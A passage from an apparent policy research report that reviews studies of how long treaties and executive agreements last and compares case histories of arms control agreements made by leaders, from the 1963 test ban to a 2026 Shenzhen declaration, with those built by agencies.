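Nyarko gives two pairs of figures for the chance that an agreement breaks down between 1982 and 2012. One pair is 50 percent for an executive agreement and 15 percent for a treaty, and the other is 40 percent and 14 percent. The first pair matches the *cumulative hazard*, so those figures are almost certainly not probabilities. The cumulative hazard adds up the risks for each year and comes out higher than the chance of ending, because an agreement can end only once.

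The second pair of figures fits the model. If 60 percent of executive agreements survive and treaties face 0.3 times the risk, then 0.60 to the power 0.3, or 86 percent, of treaties should survive and 14 percent should end. If only 50 percent of executive agreements survived, 19 percent of treaties should end, not 15 percent. It is therefore safer to say that about 40 percent of executive agreements would have ended within thirty years, against about 14 percent of treaties.

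These percentages are also model estimates for a "typical" agreement, not simple counts. The typical agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, because those are the most common values in the data. Only 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty with Mexico is largely a projection from treaties on other subjects.

The catalogue does not separate executive agreements that rest on an act of Congress from those that a president makes alone, which earlier studies put at 5 to 6 percent of the total. Nyarko therefore made the assumption least favorable to his argument, that the shortest-lived executive agreements, up to a tenth of the total, were all made by a president alone. Treaties still lasted longer after he removed those agreements.

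A second check in the published article changes the interpretation more. As Cohen (2019) points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, executive agreements that Congress approved after seeing the text may last about as long as treaties. The ones that end sooner are those presidents make under authority Congress granted in advance, sometimes decades earlier. This fits the idea that a legislature's approval of a particular deal gives it defenders, and suggests that approval by two-thirds of the Senate may not be essential. But Congress rarely approves agreements after seeing the text, and most examples are about trade, so the evidence is thin.

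The working paper that preceded the article went further, concluding that treaties last longer *because* they require more political effort from a president. To test this, Nyarko split the agreements by how much Senate support the president had when making them. If effort explains why treaties last longer, their advantage should be larger when support was low. It was only slightly larger, with coefficients of −1.315 for low support and −1.171 for high support, which put a treaty's risk of ending at 0.27 and 0.31 times that of an executive agreement. Nyarko called this evidence preliminary, since no president in the period could get a treaty through without votes from the other party. The test does not appear in the main text of the published article.

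### Agreements that were meant to be short

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos thinks Nyarko left out the most important variable, the end date that the parties to many agreements choose at the start. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) compares an agreement that ends on its chosen date to a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken leg has healed.

Her examples are mostly commercial. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on farm surpluses between 1957 and 1967, each with different goods and quantities. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix them permanently, but African producers, whose harvests were growing, wanted to keep them flexible. A limited term let both sides sign. Governments then renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.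 Nyarko's method would count a chain like this as a series of endings, although the cooperation lasted for decades.

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, 76 of which included the United States. One team of coders recorded whether each agreement involved high uncertainty about how its benefits might shift, and a separate team recorded its provisions. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve that uncertainty, and far more likely to have a fixed term.

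Nyarko's method partly addresses this objection. He controlled for subject, so he compared farm deals mainly with other farm deals, and he removed the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, which must have excluded many one-off and short-term arrangements. But neither step accounts for the difference between an executive agreement with a ten-year term and a treaty on the same subject with no set term. Koremenos did not rerun his model with the intended term added, so she has not shown how much of the gap would disappear. Her objection still means that his results don't establish that treaties are more *reliable*, but the narrower finding that they stay in the catalogue longer stands.

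The problem is acute in arms control because many of the most important agreements have fixed terms. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 December 2009 at the end of its fifteen-year term, and New START replaced it. Nyarko mentions START I because the catalogue was slow to drop it. His data show that the treaty ended but don't distinguish its expiry from a president abandoning a treaty.

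An agreement can also last a long time because it requires very little. Koremenos contrasts the coffee quotas, which changed what governments did, with the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but, in her view, required less change from the United States. A ten-year missile limit may be a deeper commitment than a declaration that stays in force for fifty years.

### Why agreements left the list, and who wanted a treaty

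Edward Swaine, a law professor who had worked on a standard American reference work on treaties, points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* does not give the reason an agreement was dropped. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the United States withdrew, its partner withdrew, or another agreement replaced it. The catalogue also continues to list agreements that a government is breaking and agreements that everyone has forgotten.

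This objection is correct, and no control variable can fix the problem. Recording who caused each of the roughly 1,600 endings, and how, would be laborious but possible. Doing so for arms control agreements alone would be quite manageable.

Swaine also looked at who chooses the form, because Nyarko's explanation works best if presidents pick a treaty to impress a foreign partner. He went back to the examples that scholars usually give and found that the Senate, not the Soviet Union, insisted on a treaty for SALT II. For the 2002 Moscow Treaty, Russia wanted a binding agreement, but US senators demanded that it take the form of a treaty. If senators demand a vote mainly on agreements they expect to matter for a long time, treaties would last longer even if the vote itself had no effect.

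Nyarko replies that adding subject controls hardly changed his estimate. He argues that for hidden differences to explain the whole gap, two tax agreements would have to differ from each other more than a tax agreement differs from an arms limitation agreement. This argument may hold for tax, where many agreements follow a similar pattern. It is less convincing for defence, where 99 percent of agreements were not treaties and the other 1 percent presumably differed in some way that made someone want a Senate vote.

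### New leaders with new supporters

Unlike Nyarko, who counted years, Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes counted changes of leader, which bears more directly on whether an agreement outlives its signers. Their 2022 book, *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, covers all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. For each new leader, they recorded whether that person depended on different groups in society than their predecessor had, then looked at whether foreign policy changed.

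In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about the book, Mattes (2023) explains that it examines four policies because a pattern that appears in all four is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one. Military alliances are often binding treaties that need a legislature's consent. Votes in the UN General Assembly are not binding, and the executive decides them alone. Economic sanctions fall somewhere between, and trade matters far more to voters than the other three.

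In all four areas, policy was more likely to change when the new leader had different supporters, though for sanctions this holds only when the United States, an unusually steady user of them, is left out. Democracies were at least as stable as other countries, and often more stable, except in trade, where they also changed course when a leader with different supporters took office.

Mattes gives two reasons for the steadiness of democracies. The first is that a leader who needs about half the voters will usually share many of them with the previous leader, whereas a military ruler who depends on a few generals may share none. President Biden kept much of President Trump's trade policy, which she attributes partly to both men competing for blue-collar voters. The second is that legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct changes in policy. Officials may not be able to refuse a leader,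 she says, but they can slow the change down. When President Duterte of the Philippines announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China, the shift largely did not happen, in part because the American alliance was so ingrained in the Philippine bureaucracy.

An earlier article by Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) studied only alliances and found a similar result. Governments were more likely to break an alliance early after a new leader with different supporters took power, and democratic institutions weakened this effect.

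These findings support the distinction between an ordinary change of leader and a change of governing coalition. They are also some evidence that officials help maintain continuity, though the studies did not measure officials' influence separately from that of courts or legislatures. They apply less directly to arms control, because few voters have as much at stake in a missile limit as an exporter has in a trade deal.

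The data also stop in 2018, and conditions may have changed since. Mattes worried in 2023 that polarisation could remove the shared voters who keep successive leaders' policies similar, and could lead new governments to reverse policies simply because the other side had made them. The American withdrawals of January 2026 look more like the reversals she worried about than the steadiness she and Leeds found.

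McGillivray and Smith tested a related idea on trade in 2004. Their theory, that partners punish a particular leader and start afresh with the next, predicts that a change of leader should matter most where leaders are hard to remove. They found that trade between two countries changed little when a democracy changed leader, but considerably when a non-democracy did. This is in slight tension with Leeds and Mattes's exception for trade, but the two studies count different events. McGillivray and Smith counted any change of leader, while Leeds and Mattes singled out those that brought in different supporters. Many changes of leader in a democracy could therefore have no effect, even if the few that bring in different supporters have a large one.

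An agreement between the United States and China or Russia would then face different risks on each side. The United States changes its governing coalition often, but more people there can obstruct a reversal. Such changes are rare in China and Russia, but a new leader there may face less restraint.

### Arms control negotiations on their own

Arms control makes up a tiny part of the data in most of these studies, but Amy Nelson's doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), covers only arms control. Its dataset consists of 43 bilateral and multilateral negotiations from 1945 to 2010, including talks that failed.

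Nelson distinguishes *risk*, where negotiators can roughly estimate the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. The standard advice for reducing risk is to keep an agreement narrow, small and short, which makes it easier to reach, but she argues that this causes problems later. Agreements lasted better when they had a wide range of terms, including *confidence- and security-building measures* such as notifying the other side of exercises and letting its observers attend. Several such measures together can deal with events that nobody foresaw at the signing.

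Her leading example is the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and came with intrusive inspections. It outlived the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact, the alliance on one side of the treaty. Her contrasting example is SALT I, which she says lacked durability because of its limited scope and duration.

Both examples are less clear than they look. Russia stopped implementing the CFE treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023, so the treaty's many provisions did not stop a government that no longer wanted it from leaving. The SALT I talks produced not only the five-year interim agreement but also the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was short and narrow and lasted thirty years.

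The direction of causation is also uncertain. Governments that accept inspectors on their bases and regular exchanges of data have probably already decided that they want the arrangement to last. In that case, the long list of terms partly reflects their commitment and only partly creates it. A study of 43 negotiations can do little to separate the two effects, because it can control for only a few differences at once.

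A strength of Nelson's design is that it includes failed talks, among them one failure by officials and one by leaders. Officials from NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe for years without a result, and Nelson identifies a lack of high-level interest as one cause. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but also left without an agreement. Gorbachev had proposed the meeting less than two weeks earlier, and it had no agreed agenda. A study that measures how long agreements last from their entry into force would miss both cases. If either route fails more often before signing, the agreements it does produce will be a more select group, and how long they last may overstate how well that route works.

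### What nobody has coded

Nyarko recorded the signing president, subject, partner and legal form of each agreement, but not who proposed it or settled its terms. Leeds and Mattes coded leaders' supporters. Koremenos coded the problems that agreements address and the provisions they contain, and Nelson's main variables concern risk and uncertainty. None of these studies estimates whether leader-driven agreements last longer than bureaucracy-driven ones.

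The available lists also omit some of the agreements that such an estimate would need. *Treaties in Force* leaves out secret agreements and non-binding ones. According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022), non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) describes the official system for disclosing executive agreements as a failure. The missing agreements probably include many summit promises and quiet arrangements between armed services.

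Suppose that someone did code every agreement by origin. A simple comparison could still give the wrong answer, because leaders and agencies do not choose their subjects at random. Leaders may take up the hardest ones, such as the size of a nuclear arsenal, since nobody below them can make the concessions. Agencies may handle technical ones, such as how ships should signal to each other, where both sides gain and no politician objects. Here is an invented example with 100 agreements of each kind, showing how many are still in force after twenty years:

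| Subject | Leader-driven | Bureaucracy-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Technical | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Leader-driven agreements do better than bureaucracy-driven ones on both hard and technical subjects. They do much worse overall because most of them are on hard subjects. A reader who saw only the overall figures in the bottom row would wrongly favor bureaucracy-driven agreements.

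The bias could also run the other way. Leaders like success, and they may step in when officials have done most of the work and only the signing remains. Cohen suspects something similar of the choice of legal form. The UN convention on the rights of disabled people went to the Senate as a treaty, although its supporters presented it as restating existing American law, while the more contentious Paris climate agreement did not. Presidents may risk the difficult procedure when the substance is easy or the matter is not urgent. The Senate did not approve the convention, but if presidents generally sent it their easiest promises, treaties would look stronger than they are.

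Sorting agreements by subject, as in the invented table, would remove only some of this distortion, because two agreements on missiles can differ enormously in how much each side gives up, and catalogues don't record that. The negotiating records show who first raised the subject, what officials had already prepared, what each side conceded, and who was in power when the agreement ended.

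## Case histories of agreements made mainly between leaders

Letters, memoranda and news reports contain answers to most of those questions for seven agreements that heads of government made largely between themselves. The oldest is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground, and the newest is a declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, the share that failed is not a reliable estimate of how often such agreements fail. Their histories show whether a new leader or something else ended the ones that failed.

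### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but permits them underground. Officials had worked on a test ban for five years before leaders took over. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference in Geneva where experts from both blocs concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. Formal talks began that autumn and stalled over inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded such visits as spying. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,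 was offering three.

On 16 March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Kennedy with several ideas, including sending Khrushchev a personal emissary such as the diplomat Averell Harriman or Kennedy's brother Robert (State Department, *Editorial Note*). A month later the two leaders jointly offered to send "very senior representatives" who would speak for them and deal directly with Khrushchev in Moscow (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev accepted the offer.

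According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, written that August, the decision to negotiate evidently came from Kennedy's private exchanges with the other two leaders, and few American officials knew of it before he announced it in a speech on 10 June. Senior officials met three days later with four possible subjects for the Moscow talks. The Defense Department preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, partly as a way to drop the comprehensive test ban. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, raised the partial ban, but others doubted its value. The partial ban got little serious attention in Washington until 2 July, when Khrushchev said publicly that he would sign a ban covering only air, space and water.

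Harriman's team had a text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty after ten days of talks in July 1963. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Khrushchev refused even one inspection at the first meeting, and that the Soviet geophysicists whom the Americans knew did not answer their phones. The treaty needed no inspections because it left out underground tests.

The treaty could almost count as mixed, because the United States had offered a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and both sides had learned from years of technical talks which explosions they could detect. But the leaders decided to negotiate, and Khrushchev settled the main term by changing his position.

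All three leaders left office within about a year of the treaty taking effect on 10 October 1963. Macmillan resigned eight days later, Kennedy was assassinated in November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following October. The treaty is still in force, although the United States has changed presidents twelve times since it took effect, nine times from one party to the other, and the Soviet Union has ceased to exist.

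The Limited Test Ban Treaty has a simple rule, with no warhead totals to count and few definitions to argue over, although Washington and Moscow complained about each other's underground tests when radioactive debris leaked across a border. Each side could also check the other's compliance on its own, since an explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect far away. The treaty therefore had no inspections or data exchanges that a new leader in Moscow could stop.

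The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by agreeing to a vigorous programme of underground tests and better equipment for monitoring the Soviet Union. He also promised the weapons laboratories more money. Kreps and colleagues describe this kind of concession to sceptics. The concessions gave much of what they wanted to the people most likely to urge a later president to withdraw, but they also meant that the arms race continued through underground tests for three decades.

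Senate approval alone cannot explain why the Limited Test Ban Treaty has lasted, because later presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty, which the Senate had also approved. It probably mattered more that the superpowers found the treaty easy to comply with, since they could still develop nearly any warhead they wanted by testing underground. France and China, which still relied on tests in the air, stayed out of the treaty and continued those tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

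No American president has yet had a strong reason to leave the 1963 treaty. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing late in 2025. A contained underground test would end the moratorium the United States has observed since 1992 but would not break the treaty.

### The Vladivostok accord

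In November 1974 President Ford, three months into office, met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev near Vladivostok. The 1972 SALT I limits on missiles were due to expire in 1977, and the official delegations working on a replacement were far apart. According to the Ford Library, Ford had agreed to meet only if preliminary talks could find a basis for agreement. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, did most of the preliminary negotiating on a trip to Moscow in October.

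The two leaders settled the central question by limiting each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads. The equal totals met a demand of Congress and the Defense Department, according to a Reagan Library summary of the meeting. But the accord was only a political commitment, which the two sides recorded in a communiqué and an aide-memoire (an agreed note of the terms) for their negotiators to turn into a treaty. It left open whether the limits covered cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire.

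Ford did not close those gaps in his last two years, and he let the talks slow as he faced a hard election campaign in 1976. Jimmy Carter then took office with different supporters and greater ambitions. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, offered Moscow two proposals. The "comprehensive" one would have cut the total to between 1,800 and 2,000 and added limits on new missiles. The other would have kept the Vladivostok numbers and left cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber to a later round.

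Moscow refused both proposals. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had told Vance on 21 March that neither gave a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive version looked even worse than the limited one, according to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1977). Brezhnev had staked his prestige on the accord, and American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* says the Soviets saw the deeper cuts as a repudiation of it.

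Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of a new leader disrupting an understanding between two others. But the Soviets also turned down the proposal that stayed close to Vladivostok, so the unsettled weapons would have been a problem for Ford too if he had won. The accord's main limits also returned in the SALT II treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. The treaty began with the same total of 2,400 and kept the limit of 1,320. The Senate never voted on it, but the United States broadly observed its limits until 1986, including under Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it.

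Leadership turnover delayed the accord by about two years without destroying its main terms. Brezhnev was still in power to insist on them, and delegations on both sides had spent 1975 and 1976 drafting a treaty around them. If he had also left office, neither country's leader would have been backing the agreed numbers, and it is hard to say whether the draft alone would have been enough to preserve them.

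### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

After hardliners in Moscow failed to seize power in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control thousands of Soviet *tactical* nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for use in battle. He asked his advisers for ideas in early September. On 27 September, he announced cuts that the United States would make on its own and called on the Soviet Union to do the same. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* (2018), Bush's team contacted Gorbachev, Russian President Boris Yeltsin and allied leaders too late for detailed consultation. Gorbachev's response was cautious but positive.

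The United States promised to destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground missiles. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in "normal circumstances", which left it free to put them back in a crisis. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery, warheads for tactical missiles and nuclear mines, and to move naval weapons into central storage, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Both sides made these promises in speeches, without negotiations between delegations or votes in a legislature. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes them as politically binding and impossible to verify.

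The first change of leader came within three months, when the Soviet Union dissolved and Gorbachev resigned. On 29 January 1992, the day after Bush announced further American cuts, Yeltsin confirmed the pledges and added to them. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, kept the pledges of his Republican predecessor, and in 1994 his administration went further by giving up the option of putting nuclear weapons back on surface ships.

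The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch calls this the largest cut in so short a time in the country's history, though not all of it came from these initiatives. Most of the cuts were hard for a successor to reverse. Clinton could have broken a promise to remove artillery shells, but he would have had to build new ones to replace those already dismantled.

The Russian record is disputed. In October 2004, after an American official voiced doubts, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia had "practically carried out in full" its pledges on these weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. Nobody outside Russia can confirm this, because the two governments have never exchanged data on how many of them they hold or where. An American admiral said in March 2026 that Russia had up to 2,000 warheads for shorter-range systems, while the Federation of American Scientists,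 a research group, estimates 1,477. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives both figures and adds that the State Department had not yet seen signs of a large-scale increase. Moscow no longer regards the initiatives as politically binding.

The evidence that the handover from Yeltsin to Vladimir Putin caused Russia's shortfall is weak. Yeltsin had eight years to finish what he promised, and money was short. Later, NATO enlargement and the decline of Russia's conventional forces gave any Russian leader a reason to keep the warheads. Vaynman's argument that rivals need inspections fits this case better than the change of leader does. Without inspections, the United States could not tell whether or when Russia had stopped early.

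### The Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush also preferred to cut warheads without negotiating. At a summit with Putin in November 2001, he announced that the United States would reduce its long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, a range based on a Pentagon review. Putin announced reductions of his own at the summit and again a month later. Bush intended to stop at these announcements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) says that his administration wrote the cuts into a treaty only because Russia insisted.

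In negotiating the 2002 Moscow Treaty, Russian officials wanted definitions, counting rules and procedures for eliminating weapons like those in the START treaties, plus a statement about American missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). They got a legally binding text and very little else. PONARS Eurasia's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Relations* notes that the treaty was three pages long and never defined exactly what the two sides had to reduce. The deadline for the reductions was 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, so it would not have required either side to stay at the lower level afterwards. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice.

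The two governments relied on START I inspections to verify the Moscow Treaty's cuts, but the Arms Control Association pointed out that START I would expire three years before the deadline for those cuts. The State Department's verification bureau judged that it could not effectively verify the cuts without START I's measures.

The Moscow Treaty took effect in June 2003, and both sides carried it out smoothly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) reports. They skipped some planned consultations because there was so little to discuss, and from 2006 they talked instead about what would follow START I. Dmitry Medvedev succeeded Putin as president in 2008, though Putin remained the dominant figure as prime minister, and Barack Obama succeeded Bush in 2009. Obama did not attack Bush's treaty, but replaced it in February 2011 with a stricter one, New START.

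The Moscow Treaty did well by the legal measure, but this was a very easy test because the treaty recorded cuts that both presidents had already announced and wanted for their own reasons. Neither they nor their successors had much temptation to break it. The treaty also did little to make its replacement, New START, possible. Its negotiators worked mainly from the experience of START I, which had included inspections and data exchanges.

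### The Singapore statement

In March 2018, South Korean envoys brought an invitation to the White House for Donald Trump to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Trump accepted on the spot, before his officials had prepared a position. They met in Singapore on 12 June and signed a joint statement promising new relations, efforts towards a lasting peace, North Korean work towards "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula, and the return of the remains of American soldiers. Trump also told Kim that he would suspend military exercises with South Korea.

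The statement was a political commitment of a few short paragraphs. Robert King, a former American envoy on North Korean human rights, judged that it listed broad goals without any concrete action by either side. Officials were supposed to follow up. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went to Pyongyang in October, and envoys met near Stockholm in January 2019 to discuss how to carry out the commitments, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

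Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 but cancelled lunch and the signing ceremony and left early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*. Kim had offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from most of the recent UN sanctions. That would have left him with other nuclear sites and all his missiles, and Trump wanted more. Kim still supported the Singapore text. Sigal (2020) quotes him praising it as a landmark in relations while calling the American position at Hanoi "absolutely impracticable".

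North Korea resumed missile launches in May 2019 after an eighteen-month pause. American and North Korean officials met in Stockholm that October but, according to the New Zealand Herald, only confirmed their differences. Press reports suggested that the United States had offered to ease sanctions on coal and textiles for three years in exchange for inspections at Yongbyon. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S.-North Korea Talks Failed Again*, the deeper problem was that the two governments had never agreed on what denuclearization meant.

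Turnover cannot explain the failure, because Trump stayed in office for fifteen months after the talks stalled and Kim is still in power. Their personal relationship was about as warm as relationships between enemies get, but it did not supply the missing definition. The Biden administration later offered talks and North Korea did not take them up, but by then little of the agreement was left.

### Obama and Xi on commercial hacking

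In 2015 the United States accused Chinese government hackers of stealing company secrets on a vast scale. It had indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions. Two weeks before his state visit to Washington that September, Xi Jinping sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, who negotiated with American officials for several days. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

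This was a political commitment, but it called for ministers from both countries to meet twice a year on cybercrime. They held three such meetings before Obama left office.

The early evidence is mixed. Within weeks, the security company CrowdStrike said that groups it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. FireEye, another security company, reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but in its data the fall started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye gave several possible causes, including the indictments, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his anti-corruption campaign, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients.

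In October 2017 the Trump administration and the Chinese government said they would continue to carry out the pledge Obama and Xi had made. But in March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to support commercial hacking. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China was now well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies for China's Ministry of State Security, and the British government joined the United States in saying that China had broken the pledge.

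China denies all this, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a theft broke the rule, because that depends on the theft's purpose. A stolen jet engine design may help an air force, an aircraft manufacturer or both. The apparent lull may also have been partly due to a change in who did the hacking, since much of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were harder to catch.

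If the American account is right and compliance did worsen from 2017, Xi's government broke a promise that Xi himself had made. Only the United States had changed leaders. That change may have mattered indirectly, because Obama's threat of sanctions ended when he left office, and the trade war that Trump started in 2018 left Beijing with less to lose. The pledge would then have depended on pressure that Obama kept up personally. However, the Justice Department's indictments describe intrusions that continued through Obama's last years, so it is about as plausible that China gradually returned to its earlier practices.

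### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump had wanted three-way nuclear arms talks with China and Russia since his first term. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no limit on American or Russian long-range nuclear forces. On 19 November, Trump met Xi and Putin together on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen, with the stated aim of denuclearization. The three presidents issued a short "Declaration toward Peace".

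In the declaration, the leaders promised to maintain strategic stability, repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026), who is scathing about the whole text in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that this dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The rest of the declaration deals with UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

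Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plans for arms control talks. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would maintain working-level coordination. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

The obstacle to anything firmer is mostly the difference in arsenal sizes. China has more than 600 warheads, whereas the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. Beijing has always said that the other two must make deep cuts before it joins in. Xi's statement gives a little hope because it did not repeat this condition, as Xiaodon Liang observes in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*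 (2026). But Trump told Fox News that same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the same condition with a specific number.

Earlier dialogues of this kind broke down without a change of leader. The United States and China met once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. American and Russian officials met three times under the Biden administration, but the United States ended the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. About seven weeks before the invasion, the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers had jointly repeated the same line about nuclear war.

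It is too early to say whether the Shenzhen declaration has lasted, and it contains so little that a breach would be hard to identify. The first sign that it is lasting would be an official meeting with an agenda. After that, domestic politics will matter. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, and the leader of the Senate Democrats, Charles Schumer, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Any treaty based on the declaration would need Democratic votes, and Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 after two years of such criticism.

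### Which of the seven turnover broke

The counts below include each new leader until the agreement ended or stalled, with Putin counted as Russia's leader throughout Medvedev's presidency.

| Agreement | Legal form | New leaders, US | New leaders, other side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Senate treaty | 12 | 6 (Soviet Union, then Russia) | In force |
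| Vladivostok accord, 1974 | Political commitment | 1 | 0 | Carter reopened it; SALT II kept its main numbers |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Political commitment | 6 | 2 | American cuts made; Russian cuts disputed |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Senate treaty | 1 | 0 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| Singapore statement, 2018 | Political commitment | 0 | 0 | Stalled in 2019 |
| Pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Political commitment | 1 | 0 | Reaffirmed in 2017; US alleged breach in 2018 |
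| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | Political commitment | 0 | 0 | No dialogue scheduled |

Vladivostok is the only agreement that leadership turnover clearly broke, and the damage was partly temporary. Turnover may also have broken the hacking pledge, if Obama's threat of sanctions was sustaining it. Singapore failed because the two leaders had not agreed on what they were promising. Russia fell short on its half of the 1991–92 initiatives, apparently because it had reasons to keep the weapons and nobody could check. The test ban and the Moscow Treaty did not fail.

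The seven agreements went through 29 changes of leader in total, and only one new leader clearly reopened a predecessor's deal. That low rate mostly reflects the test ban and the 1991–92 initiatives, which account for 26 of the 29 changes. The other agreements faced only three changes, far too few to estimate a rate. One led to a reopening, one to an orderly replacement, and one to a reaffirmation that meant little a year later.

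The two agreements with long records required little of later leaders. Kennedy's successors could still test underground as much as they liked, and most of the weapons that Bush gave up in 1991 had been scrapped by the time Clinton might have wanted them back. But Vladivostok needed a new president to finish his predecessor's negotiation, which gave Carter a chance to change the terms.

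## Case histories of agreements built by agencies

Agreements that officials write usually need more upkeep than Kennedy's test ban or Bush's 1991 cuts. Inspectors have to visit reactors, licensing officers have to check exports against a list, and this work needs funding under every new government. Five such arrangements have lasted nearly forty years or longer. Two others, with North Korea and Iran, broke down under the next American president.

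### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

The first proposal came from Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, who suggested at the UN in 1958 that the three countries that then had nuclear weapons should not supply them to anyone else while they negotiated a test ban. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to conclude an agreement, but the Americans and Soviets could not settle what it would mean for West Germany.

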